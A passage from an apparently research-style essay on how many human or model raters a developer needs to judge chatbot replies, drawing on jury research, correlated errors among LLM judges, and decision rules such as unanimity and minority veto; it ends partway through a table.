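Common rating practice seems to use too few raters per item to meet this standard. If MultiPref's four raters per pair were a random sample of the public, 66% of the pairs would have no rater from a group that makes up 10% of the population. The group would still supply about a tenth of the ratings across the dataset, which is enough to estimate its average opinion or to train a model that predicts individual raters, but not enough for a verdict on a particular reply.

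Unlike a court, a developer pays for every additional rater on every item. With a budget of 12,000 ratings, it could have six people judge each of 2,000 replies or twelve people judge each of 1,000. Using six people per reply gives a better estimate of how acceptable the chatbot's replies are on average, because it covers more replies, while using twelve gives a more dependable verdict on each one. A developer deciding whether to allow the assisted-dying reply needs many people to judge that reply, and ratings of other replies won't help much.

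Unlike a court, the developer can also save money by starting with a small panel and adding raters only if the first few disagree. If it begins with five random raters and stops when they all agree, it will stop 59% of the time on a reply that 90% of the public accepts, but only 9% of the time on one that 60% accepts. Most of the money then goes to contested outputs. Some contested replies will still get a unanimous vote, so the developer should occasionally send unanimously judged replies to a larger panel.

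Reserving seats can also make a small panel's estimate more precise. Suppose the developer reserves three of twelve seats for religious raters, to match their share of the public, and fills the seats at random within each group. The two groups judge the assisted-dying reply so differently that much of the variation between random panels comes from how many religious raters each panel happens to include. Fixing that number makes the panel's estimate about as precise as that of seventeen raters chosen entirely at random. The method only helps with differences the developer has thought of, whereas a larger random panel is also more likely to include people with objections nobody expected.

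Adding raters to a panel cannot correct a skewed pool. If the people who sign up as raters accept the reply 70% of the time and the public accepts it 60% of the time, the typical error in estimating the public's acceptance rate (the square root of the average squared error) is 17 percentage points for a panel of twelve and 11 for a panel of a hundred. The error never falls below 10 points, however many raters the developer hires. A large panel from such a pool may do more harm than a small one, because its result will look more precise.

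Discussion also limits how large a panel should be. Smith and Saks cite the psychologist Ivan Steiner, who argued that each new member adds knowledge but makes the group harder to coordinate, so beyond some size the group does worse. They expect juries to keep improving up to a fairly large size, because jurors must remember and weigh a lot of evidence. A panel discussing one short reply may reach its limit sooner. Raters who vote alone don't need to coordinate, so the main reason to stop adding them is cost.

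### An experiment on rater panels

For panels that vote without discussion, a developer could learn most of what it needs from one large set of ratings. It might ask a representative sample of 500 people to judge the same 40 replies, then have a computer draw thousands of panels of different sizes from their votes. The drawn panels would follow the formulas above almost by construction, so the developer would mainly learn how evenly people divide on its own replies, and therefore how often a panel of five would reach a different verdict from a panel of fifty. The developer could also tell some raters that they are one of five and others that they are one of fifty, to check whether people take less care when they think their vote counts for less.

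Testing how panel size affects discussion requires a real experiment. Researchers would randomly assign people to panels of six or twelve, and every panel would discuss the same replies. A few replies would contain a planted factual error, and others would be contested, like the one about assisted dying. Members would vote privately before and after the discussion. The researchers could then count the planted errors each panel caught and the distinct objections it raised, and measure how much the final votes varied among panels of the same size.

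Recording the share of members who accept each reply, as well as the majority verdict, would make the experiment much cheaper. Doubling the size of a random panel halves the variance of that share. About 70 panels of each size, or some 1,260 people in total, would be enough to detect a difference that large on a single reply. If discussion makes the larger panels vary as much as the smaller ones, perhaps because a few talkative members dominate them, the reduction in variance that sampling theory predicts would disappear.

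A third set of participants should work in pairs of six-person panels. The two panels in a pair would discuss the reply separately and then pool their votes. A pair has as many people as a panel of twelve and costs about the same, but it gives everyone more time to speak and keeps one group's mistakes from spreading to the other. If the pairs catch as many errors as the panels of twelve and their verdicts vary less, a developer should add panels rather than enlarge existing ones.

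## Whether model judges make independent errors

Adding people to a random panel makes its verdict steadily more reliable, but adding models may not. A second judge can correct the first only on items where the two don't make the same mistake. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 30% of items. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 9% of items. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, about the average for the leading models that Kohli tested, both are wrong on 17%.

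### How correlation shrinks a panel

To measure correlated errors, researchers score each judge's answers 1 if wrong and 0 if right. They then calculate the correlation between each pair of judges' scores and average across pairs to get *r*. An *r* of 0 means the judges share no more errors than chance would produce, and an *r* of 1 means they are wrong on exactly the same items.

Suppose the errors of each of *k* judges have variance σ², and every pair of judges has the same correlation *r*. The average of their errors then has variance

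σ²(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k,

whereas the average of *n* independent errors has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the panel's correlated ones:

n<sub>eff</sub> = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Nine judges with an average correlation of r = 0.391 are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/r, or 2.56, so even a hundred judges with the same average correlation would be worth fewer than three independent votes.

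| Average error correlation | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The effective number of votes measures the precision of an average, not how often the majority is right, which also depends on the judges' accuracy. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) adds that an average over all items can miss the votes that decide the verdict. An extra judge changes a majority verdict only when the others are almost evenly split, so it could be useful on those items even if its errors usually match theirs.

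### Nine judges, about two votes

In May 2026, Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the tests, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, used 1,000 items each, all labeled by 100 people. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two explanations for a series of events. For these three tests, Kohli used the label most people chose as the correct answer. In the fourth test, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two replies, and the correct answers are fixed.

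Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would be if the judges voted independently. The simulation drew each vote separately, using each judge's actual pattern of mistakes on easy, medium and hard items. Separating the items by difficulty accounts for much of the overlap in errors that arises because some items are harder than others.

| Test | Effective votes | Panel's majority | Best single judge | Majority if votes were independent |
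| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel's accuracy was 7 to 22 percentage points lower than it would have been if the judges' errors were independent. The panel did worse than its best member on three tests, and its 0.2-point lead on MNLI is too small to be meaningful. On MNLI, removing any one of six judges raised the panel's accuracy. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it by 1.3 points, because that model's errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o.

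All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimous answers were correct 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for items on which the judges disagreed, so unanimity is some evidence that an answer is correct. But about one unanimous answer in eleven was wrong, compared with roughly one in 5,000 if the votes had been independent.

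Some of the answers counted as errors are readings that many people share. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of the items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of the people had chosen the panel's answer. Ambiguity is only part of the explanation, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes.

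Newer models have not changed the result. Li and colleagues, who compared 32 models with randomly chosen people, also calculated the effective number of votes on the same three sets of questions. They got 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00, even though their panel was more than three times as large and included models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Are human raters more independent?

For human raters, Kohli estimated 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, about twice the figures for models. Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels for each item from the pooled human answers and treating them as the votes of ten interchangeable raters. If 70 of the 100 people who labeled an item had chosen "neutral", each simulated rater had a 70% chance of choosing it, regardless of that rater's choices on other items.

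This should be about right for people drawn at random from the same pool. But pooling the labels discards the record of who gave each one, so the simulation can't show whether people with similar backgrounds tend to make the same choices. A panel hired from one such group could be worth fewer votes. The comparison also favors the humans because they supplied the correct answers, so it counts mistakes that most models share but not those that most people share.

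Evidence from actual raters supports this. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) compared the average rating of small groups of participants with the average of everyone else. Adding participants to a group brought its average much closer to everyone else's, while averaging several model judges helped only modestly. Still, GPT-5's ratings followed the others' average more closely than 29 of the 36 participants' ratings did. A single model can therefore be better than a typical rater even if a panel of five models is much worse than a panel of five raters.

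### Looking for judges that err differently

Copies of one model add the least to a panel. In July 2026, Yang and colleagues published an audit in which they asked the same model each question repeatedly, with some randomness in its answers, and took the majority answer. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of replies designed to mislead judges, the copies' errors had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Five copies of a Qwen3 model therefore count as about 1.0 independent votes by the formula, and five copies of a MiniMax model as 1.3 to 1.4.

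Across juries made up of copies of one model on LLMBar, predictions of jury accuracy that assumed independent errors were typically off by 7.8 percentage points, while those that used the measured correlation were off by 0.8. Juries of different models also did worse than independence predicts. The results for the smallest Qwen3 model are weaker evidence against independence. One copy was right 46.3% of the time, three copies 47.5% and five copies 48.2%, but a judge that is right less than half the time wouldn't benefit from independent copies either.

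*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) tested how well models could predict which of two versions would win in a company's experiment on its users. Sixteen votes from the same model and prompt were worth 1.9 to 2.6 independent ones. Judges with different models or prompts still agreed with one another far more than with the actual results.

Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's data, the average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60). *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judges to check product labels in online stores, found a larger difference, with average correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between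 them. Its judges varied in both prompt and model, and changing the prompt added little independence compared with changing the model family.

A judge with a different design may not help much either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They took Jev's twelve most confident wrong answers from each of seven test sets and checked how three ordinary language models had judged the same items. The language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Given the models' usual tendencies, independent errors would have matched about half the time. However, human raters had disagreed with one another on 62 of the 72 errors that had several ratings, so on many of these items Jev and the language models may have shared a defensible minority reading.

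A more promising method is to choose judges for how their errors combine. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models and replaced at most two of them with less accurate models, ranked 15th or lower, that made different mistakes from those that remained. The new panels were up to 1.1 points more accurate. Measured by how many randomly chosen people would be an equally good guide to human opinion, they improved by 11% to 33%. On a set of comments that people had rated for toxicity, the improved panel of five was equivalent to 1.52 people, slightly more than the 1.49 for all 32 models together. These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items.

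### Does a panel beat its best member?

In the same study, Rao and Callison-Burch combined three inexpensive language models into a panel by taking the median score, or the majority for yes-or-no questions. They used nine test sets with human judgments, ranging from chemistry answers to chatbot conversations. The panel never beat the most accurate single judge, and it was clearly worse on three sets. The largest gap was on essays by English learners, where the best judge matched the human score 30% of the time and the panel 17%. All the judges scored those essays too low, so the median was usually too low as well. The researchers picked the best judge on the same items they used for the comparison, which gives that judge some advantage.

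*SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar result for smaller models. The most accurate of the ten three-judge panels drawn from the five best judges was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best judge alone.

Judges with correlated errors can still form a useful panel. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet together they outperformed every individual judge. Whether a panel beats its best judge depends partly on how much the judges differ in skill. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) concludes that voting doesn't beat the best judge when skill is very unequal.

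Extra judges also help more when they list the errors they find instead of only voting. Wang and colleagues reduced a panel of five small and medium models to two, always removing the judge that had found the fewest errors the others missed. The panel's score for finding faulty steps in mathematics still fell from 80.8 to 73.5. A developer might likewise learn more by asking a model panel for objections to the assisted-dying reply than by asking whether it is acceptable.

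### When every judge makes the same mistake

Many developers ask people to review an output only if the model judges disagree. This saves money, but it can't catch a mistake that all the judges make. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured how often that happens. They took true statements from a fact-checking dataset and made some of them false by changing a number or a name. Three small models from different companies then decided whether to accept each statement, without looking anything up.

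All three judges accepted 15.9% of statements with a false number, about three times the rate expected from independent errors. For false names the rate was only 3.1%, but this was 18 times the rate expected from independent errors. These figures exclude false statements that GPT-4o also missed, so the judges share errors that a stronger model would catch. In a separate test of the whole procedure, checking only the statements on which the judges disagreed left 20% of all false numbers accepted.

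Using larger models did not fix this. On 190 false scientific claims, the three small models unanimously accepted 10, while a panel of larger models accepted 21. Giving the small judges a trusted source to compare with each claim did help. They then never unanimously accepted a false claim, either in the tests with changed numbers or names or in the scientific set. Their errors on the scientific claims were still somewhat correlated, though, and in practice a developer may not have such a reliable source.

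The text of the relevant laws could be a source for the legal statements in the assisted-dying reply, but not for the moral question.

### Why more judges can still reduce bias

In October 2026, Vaugrante and Hagendorff reported a result that seems to contradict much of this. Averaging the scores of three judges based on different models reduced bias by 37% for emotional tone and 35% for toxicity. Adding a second judge brought the largest improvement, and going beyond three brought little further benefit. For toxicity, bias fell from 0.16 to about 0.10 points on a seven-point scale, so a single judge was already not far off on average.

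Part of the explanation is that they measured something different. They define bias as a judge's average error over all items, so scores that are too high cancel scores that are too low. Suppose one reply deserves a 2 and another a 6. A lenient judge gives them 4 and 6, and a strict judge gives them 2 and 4. The lenient judge is one point too high on average, and the strict judge is one point too low. Averaging their scores gives 3 and 5, which has no bias. But both replies still have the wrong score, because both judges underestimated the difference between the replies.

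Model judges can lean in opposite directions and still make similar errors. In *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), five models rated the harm in medical answers. The most lenient judge and the strictest one had the highest correlation of any pair, because they agreed on which answers were worse but disagreed about how bad they were. Averaging such judges' scores corrects the overall level but does little to correct errors in ranking. If all the judges lean the same way, as judges did on the learners' essays, averaging can't correct the level either.

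The studies also used different baselines. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared groups with the average single judge, while the comparisons in the previous sections mostly used the best one. In Kohli's MNLI results, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, the best 71.8% and the panel 72.0%, so the panel clearly improved on a judge picked at random but not meaningfully on the best one. Kohli says the choice of baseline explains why Verga and colleagues found panels superior in 2024, but that can't be the full explanation, since their panel also narrowly beat its best member on most tests.

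The right baseline depends on whether the developer can tell which judge is best. A developer with plenty of items whose correct answers are known can find the best judge and may not need a panel. Without such items, a panel is safer than a judge picked at random, as in the earlier example of the lawyer whom the developer couldn't identify. A published ranking may not identify the best judge either. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied the prompt and rating scale, five different models came first for emotional tone and six for toxicity.

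### What a majority label hides

Most of these tests score the judges against the majority label or the average human rating, which treats the minority as mistaken. If a test counts "acceptable" as the correct label for the assisted-dying reply, nine models that all accept it make no errors. A panel that splits 60/40, as the public does, scores much worse because 40% of its members count as wrong.

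If the developer wants to estimate public opinion, the unanimous panel is the poor choice. It implies that 100% of people accept the reply when only 60% do, a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16. The expected squared error from asking one randomly chosen person is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Since expected squared error is inversely proportional to the size of a random sample, the nine models are as accurate as a sample of 0.24 / 0.16 = 1.5 people. If all nine had rejected the reply, their squared error would have been 0.6² = 0.36, equivalent to a sample of two-thirds of a person.

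The toxicity test by Li and colleagues is the closest real example. It used 1,000 online comments, each with at least 50 human votes, which ranged from full agreement to an even split. The 32 models were worth about 1.5 people on these comments, compared with 2.3 to 3.8 on the language questions. The two tests used different panels of models, so the subject may not be the only reason for the difference.

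Model panels seem to reflect the range of human opinion less well when people disagree more. Kohli compared the nine judges' votes with those of the 100 people. Matching the human split would have required moving 19% of the panel's votes to other labels on the third of MNLI items where people agreed most, and 35% on the third where they disagreed most. However, these disagreements were about language rather than values.

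In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models and three people rated the same set of answers about culture, and only the question they were asked changed. When they rated how well an answer did its task, agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people themselves. On two questions that were more subjective, it was only 58% and 66% as high. The drop is informative, although three people can't represent the views of a population.

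Model judges don't always agree on subjective matters. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), 21 models compared pairs of replies, and two models picked the same winner only about half the time. They agreed much more often about the replies' qualities, such as which one was more specific. For example, 19 judges split 8–11 over which advice on home workouts was better, although all 19 found the same reply more specific. If the researchers chose these comparisons because models tended to split on them, models disagree less on ordinary comparisons. The result still shows that models can weigh the same qualities differently, as people do. We can't tell from this whether models split on the same replies as the public, or in similar proportions.

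### The data that would settle it

None of these studies measures how well a model panel represents people who still disagree about values after thinking the question over. To find out, researchers would need many contested replies, each judged by a large random sample of a defined public and by a panel of models. They would also need to know which person gave which rating. Some of these people would need to judge the same replies again a few weeks later, so that researchers could separate stable views from careless answers.

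The closest existing dataset is *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which contains 15,000 ratings from 100 people on how harmful 150 prompts were. The researchers deliberately included prompts that divide opinion. They also recorded the raters' demographic and psychological traits, so others can check whether people with similar traits rate alike, which Kohli's simulation could not show. But the raters judged requests to a chatbot rather than its replies, and 100 people are too few to measure opinion within small groups.

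A new dataset would need more than the 40 replies suggested earlier for studying panel size, because Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes became stable only at about 200 to 300 items. If 100 people rated each of 250 replies, a developer would need 25,000 ratings, and the estimated share of people who accept a given reply would typically be off by about five percentage points. The dataset should include replies with clear factual errors as well as contested ones, so that researchers can compare the same models on both.

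They could then calculate how many randomly chosen people the models are equivalent to on each kind of reply, and check how much public support varies among replies that every model accepts. If it ranges from 55% to 95%, a developer can infer almost nothing from a unanimous verdict about how many people object. If the models tend to split when the public does, a developer could use their disagreement to decide which replies to show to a human panel.

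## Majority, unanimity and minority veto

A panel needs a decision rule to turn its votes into a verdict. If twelve people vote seven to five to approve the assisted-dying reply, it passes under majority rule, but the panel is hung if the verdict must be unanimous. The choice of rule matters little when nearly everyone accepts a reply, but it can determine the outcome when a reply is contested.

Suppose 60% of the public accepts a reply, and twelve randomly chosen people vote on it without discussion. The chance that all twelve approve is 0.6<sup>12</sup>, or 0.2%, and the chance that all twelve reject is far smaller. A panel of six would be unanimous about 5% of the time.

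| Votes needed, out of twelve | Panel approves | Panel rejects | Panel hangs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 67% | 16% | 18% |
| 8 | 44% | 6% | 50% |
| 9 | 23% | 2% | 76% |
| 10 | 8% | 0.3% | 91% |
| 12 | 0.2% | almost never | 99.8% |

If 95% of the public accepted the reply, only 54% of such panels would approve it unanimously, but 98% would give it at least ten votes.

Trial juries reach unanimity far more often than independent voting would predict. In a Chicago Jury Project sample of 3,576 criminal trials, twelve-person juries required to be unanimous convicted in 64.2% of cases, acquitted in 30.3% and hung in 5.5%. Nagel and Neef, in *Deductive Modeling to Determine an Optimum Jury Size*, calculated that independent jurors would each need a 96.4% chance of voting guilty to produce that conviction rate. But such jurors would practically never acquit unanimously. Real jurors don't vote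 independently, because they respond to the same evidence and talk until most of their disagreement is gone.

### The dispute over unanimity in American courts

By the late fourteenth century, English law required juries to be unanimous, and most of the American colonies adopted the rule. In 1972 the U.S. Supreme Court allowed states to relax it. The Court upheld convictions by nine of twelve jurors in *Johnson v. Louisiana* and by ten of twelve in *Apodaca v. Oregon*.

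*Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement* (Diamond, Rose and Murphy, 2005) describes the justices' disagreement about how jurors would behave. Justice White wrote for the majority that jurors would keep listening to a reasoned minority and outvote it only when further discussion had become pointless. The dissenters predicted that jurors would stop deliberating once they had enough votes, or offer the minority only "polite and academic conversation". Justice Powell, who voted with the majority, worried that requiring unanimity might lead jurors to settle on a compromise that none of them believed in. Very little evidence existed at the time, and both sides cited the same study, by Kalven and Zeisel.

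In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the Court reversed its earlier position and required state juries to be unanimous to convict someone of a serious crime. It relied mainly on the history of the right to a jury trial, so the ruling did not settle which justices had been right about jurors in 1972. The ruling also does not cover civil trials. In 2005, only eighteen states required unanimity in civil cases, and most others accepted majorities of two-thirds to five-sixths.

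### How jurors deliberate when they need not agree

Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington tested the dissenters' prediction in an experiment published in 1983. They had 69 mock juries deliberate on the same criminal case and randomly assigned each jury to need twelve, ten or eight votes out of twelve for a verdict. According to Diamond and colleagues, juries that didn't have to be unanimous more often took a formal vote within the first ten minutes and then voted repeatedly until they had a verdict. Juries that had to be unanimous waited longer to vote and discussed the evidence more thoroughly. Their members also rated their juries as more thorough and open-minded. Given the random assignment, the voting rules probably caused these differences.

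Of the 69 juries, 13 did not return the verdict that most members had favored at the start. Four hung and nine reached a different verdict. Jurors chose among four possible verdicts, which may leave more room for persuasion than a choice between approving and rejecting a reply.

Other experiments are less consistent. Devine and colleagues list one in which jurors disagreed more and shared more information under a unanimity rule, but a second part of the same study found no significant effect on verdicts or deliberation time. In another, jurors who convicted under a unanimity rule were more certain of the defendant's guilt, but the rule did not affect verdicts, deliberation time or memory of the testimony. The rule seems to affect how juries talk more reliably than it affects their verdicts.

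Mock jurors may also work less hard than real ones. The Arizona Project addressed this by filming 50 real civil juries between 1998 and 2001, with the permission of the state's supreme court. Each jury had eight members and needed six votes for a verdict. About half of the cases involved traffic accidents. More than 95% of jurors agreed to take part, but lawyers and litigants often refused, so the researchers filmed only 22% of the eligible trials.

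Thirty-three of the juries were unanimous on every claim, one hung, and the other 16 outvoted at least one holdout. Diamond and colleagues found that jurors generally debated the evidence seriously, and some tried to persuade a holdout whose vote they did not need. One jury applauded when the last member joined the rest. But in 37 of the 50 cases, someone mentioned the six-vote rule before the jury reached a verdict. Someone mentioned it in the first ten minutes in six of the 16 juries that ended with holdouts, compared with six of the 33 unanimous ones.

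Some juries used the rule to cut off discussion, as the dissenters in *Johnson* had feared. In one case, the foreperson asked the bailiff whether a juror who disagreed with the others could go home. After learning that the juror had to stay, the foreperson told him, "no offense, but we are going to ignore you." In another, jurors began signing the verdict form while a holdout was still explaining why the plaintiff deserved a modest award. Two of them seemed to see her point, but a third replied that they were already signing. The judge in that case would also have awarded the plaintiff something.

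After the trials, jurors rated their experience on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Question | Outvoted holdouts | Majority on the same juries | Members of unanimous juries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How influential were you? | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| How open-minded were the other jurors? | 4.4 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| How thoroughly did the jury consider others' views? | 4.9 | 5.8 | 6.2 |

Losing might explain the holdouts' low ratings, but jurors on the winning side also rated their deliberations as less thorough than members of unanimous juries did. Diamond and colleagues take this as evidence for a unanimity rule, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because all 50 juries worked under the same six-vote rule. It shows that jurors were happier with deliberations that ended in agreement. The randomized experiment by Hastie and his coauthors is better evidence that requiring agreement improves deliberation.

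People outside the jury room also seem to prefer unanimity. In a survey that Diamond and colleagues cite, community residents considered unanimous verdicts in criminal cases more accurate and fairer than majority verdicts. A developer might likewise find a unanimous panel verdict easier to defend to the public, but only if the panel can reach one without pressuring members to give up their views.

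### Were the holdouts unreasonable?

The Arizona recordings offer little support for the common argument that verdicts should be allowed without unanimity so that one stubborn or irrational person can't block a sensible majority. Holdouts did not differ significantly from other jurors in age, gender, race, education or occupation, and they spoke about as much. They did not consistently favor plaintiffs or defendants. Diamond and colleagues found no case in which a holdout's position depended on misremembering the evidence or misunderstanding the law. Most disagreements were about which witnesses to believe.

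In one case, the majority thought a property owner was not liable for a dangerous condition if he believed it was safe. The holdout correctly argued that the owner's belief was irrelevant. The jury stopped discussing the point when a vote showed that the majority didn't need the holdout's vote. Under a unanimity rule, the jury might have asked the judge.

The judges also recorded how they would have decided each case. In the 14 cases with holdouts where a comparison was possible, the judge agreed with the majority in eight and with the holdouts in six. Judges agreed with unanimous juries about 80% of the time. A difficult case could both split the jury and lead the judge to disagree with the majority, so this does not establish that the holdouts were right. But jurors on divided juries did not rate their cases as closer than jurors on unanimous juries did. A panel that dismisses its holdouts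 as eccentric will probably be wrong about many of them, even on questions that have a correct answer.

### How often juries hang

Unanimity is only practical if most groups can reach it, and in American courts they can.

| Juries | Votes needed | Share that hung |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal trials in the Chicago Jury Project | 12 of 12 | 5.5% |
| Delaware civil trials, 1997–1999 | 12 of 12 | 2.7% |
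| Federal civil trials, 1980–1997 | 6 of 6 | 0.8% |
| Civil trials in the Arizona Project | 6 of 8 | 2% (one jury) |

These rows do not isolate the effect of the rule, because the cases also differed. Nagel and Neef point out that lawyers decide which cases to take to trial partly based on what kind of jury will hear them, so changing the rule could change which cases go to trial.

Diamond and colleagues estimate the effect of a five-sixths rule from the final votes of hung juries. In a study of thirty large urban courts, the hung-jury rate in criminal cases was about 6.2%. In a related study of four courts, 58% of hung juries ended with at least three holdouts, so they would still have hung if only ten of twelve votes had been required. A five-sixths rule would therefore reduce the rate to 0.58 × 6.2% = 3.6%. This calculation assumes that jurors would deliberate the same way under the new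 rule, which the experiment by Hastie and his coauthors gives reason to doubt.

In civil cases the savings would be even smaller. If 3% of juries hang and a weaker rule halves that figure, another 1.5% of trials would end in a verdict. Only about a third of hung criminal cases go to a second trial, so if civil cases are similar, the weaker rule would avoid a retrial in about one case in 200. Many more juries than that would stop deliberating with a disagreement unresolved. About a third of the Arizona juries did, along with 34% of civil juries in Ohio and 57% in Kentucky.

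A panel judging contested outputs would probably hang more often than a jury. Courts have low hung-jury rates partly because the evidence in many trials points clearly one way. In the 60/40 example, by contrast, 76% of random twelve-person panels start with between four and eight members on each side. Across the mock-jury studies that Devine and colleagues reviewed, between 29% and 71% of twelve-person juries with such splits hung. The short time limits in those experiments inflate the figures, but more time may not help people who disagree about whether assisted dying is wrong.

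### How unanimity can convict more innocent people

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) uses a model of strategic voting to challenge the intuition that requiring every juror to agree protects innocent defendants. A juror in the model considers when her own vote could change the verdict, which under unanimity happens only when everyone else has voted to convict.

In a simple version, guilt and innocence are equally likely before the trial. Each of twelve jurors forms a private impression of the evidence that is correct 70% of the time, and each wants to convict if guilt is more likely than innocence. Conviction takes all twelve votes, and anything less means acquittal.

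Suppose one juror has the impression that the defendant is innocent. If the other eleven all vote guilty, and are voting honestly, then eleven impressions point to guilt and one to innocence. The odds of guilt are (0.7/0.3)<sup>11−1</sup>, or about 4,800 to 1. The juror should therefore ignore her own impression and vote guilty. But if everyone reasons this way, eleven guilty votes no longer reveal eleven guilty impressions. The model settles into an equilibrium, in which no juror can do better by changing strategy alone. Jurors with a guilty impression always vote guilty, and those with an innocent impression do so with probability *s*, where

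[(0.7 + 0.3s) / (0.3 + 0.7s)]<sup>11</sup> = 0.7 / 0.3.

The left side measures how strongly eleven guilty votes point to guilt, and the right side measures how strongly one juror's own impression points to innocence. The two sides are equal at s = 0.82, so jurors who think the defendant is innocent vote guilty 82% of the time.

| Rule and behavior | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
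| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 of 12, honest voting | 3.9% | 12% |
| 12 of 12, honest voting | less than 0.0001% | 99% |
| 12 of 12, strategic voting | 21% | 48% |

When jurors vote strategically, a unanimity rule convicts more innocent defendants and acquits more guilty ones than a majority rule does. Enlarging the jury doesn't help, since a jury of six would convict 19% of innocent defendants. The result depends heavily on how sure jurors want to be before they convict. If they need to be 90% sure of guilt, a jury voting strategically under unanimity convicts only about 0.5% of innocent defendants, although it acquits 86% of guilty ones.

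The same reasoning could affect a panel that must be unanimous to approve the legal statements in the assisted-dying reply. A rater who thinks she has found an error might reason that her vote matters only if the other eleven found nothing wrong, and that if they did, she has probably misread the law. If she therefore approves, the error may get through.

A laboratory test in 2000 found that people do vote this way to some extent. Participants received private information about which of two states was true and then voted under different rules. Under unanimity, many voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. But contrary to the theory, groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule. The results from groups that voted without discussion can be explained by assuming that people usually choose the better option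 but sometimes make mistakes, since one stray vote for innocence is enough to block a unanimous conviction.

### How discussion and mistrials change the result

Unlike juries in the simple model, real juries must also be unanimous to acquit, and they talk before voting. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) adds each feature to a model of strategic voting, the first as the possibility of a mistrial and the second as a limited form of communication. Both versions have general conditions under which jurors do best by voting honestly, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

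If a split vote causes a mistrial, a lone vote for innocence leads to another trial instead of an acquittal, so a juror who thinks the defendant is innocent risks less by voting honestly. Her vote could also matter when all the others vote to acquit, because voting guilty would then block a verdict she agrees with. Discussion helps too, because jurors can share their impressions directly instead of guessing them from how a vote might turn out.

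In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds and unanimity rules, both in groups whose members wanted the same thing and in groups with conflicting interests. Without discussion, the rules produced significantly different outcomes. Discussion greatly reduced those differences and improved the groups' decisions under every rule. However, the differences returned in a later experiment that made participants pay to communicate, so the choice of rule may still matter when a developer pays raters for every minute of discussion.

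Members' personal stakes in their votes also matter. *The Value of Consensus* (Breitmoser and Valasek, 2017) studies committees whose members face consequences for their own votes as well as for the group's decision. Under majority rule, one vote often doesn't change the outcome, so members can vote to protect themselves and leave the decision to others. Requiring consensus for either decision can give members a reason to communicate honestly. Raters may be in this position if a developer scores them individually, for example by how often they match other raters. The effect on real rater panels is untested.

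Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, reports Feddersen's view that unanimity seems to encourage discussion less than some people had believed. But the mock-jury results support unanimity on this point, at least when the group has time to talk.

The strategic argument is weaker for contested outputs, because it works only if a member treats other people's votes as evidence that she is mistaken. Someone who believes that helping a person to die is always wrong may see eleven approvals as evidence about public opinion, but not as a reason to think the practice is acceptable. If the default is rejection, a unanimity rule lets her block the output even when the other eleven members approve it, and she has good reason to do so.

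### Minority veto among model judges

Model judges often have the opposite problem of approving too much. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models wrote comments on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students and then judged one another's comments. Human experts marked each comment from six of the models as valid or invalid. Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. Since only about 7.5% of comments were invalid, a judge that approved almost everything could still seem accurate.

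The researchers therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four of 14 votes are negative. They used each panel to estimate what share of the comments from each of the six models was valid. The maximum error is the largest gap, across the six models, between the panel's estimate and the experts' figure.

| Decision rule | Maximum error, original votes | Maximum error, repaired votes |
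| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 14.8% | 4.8% |
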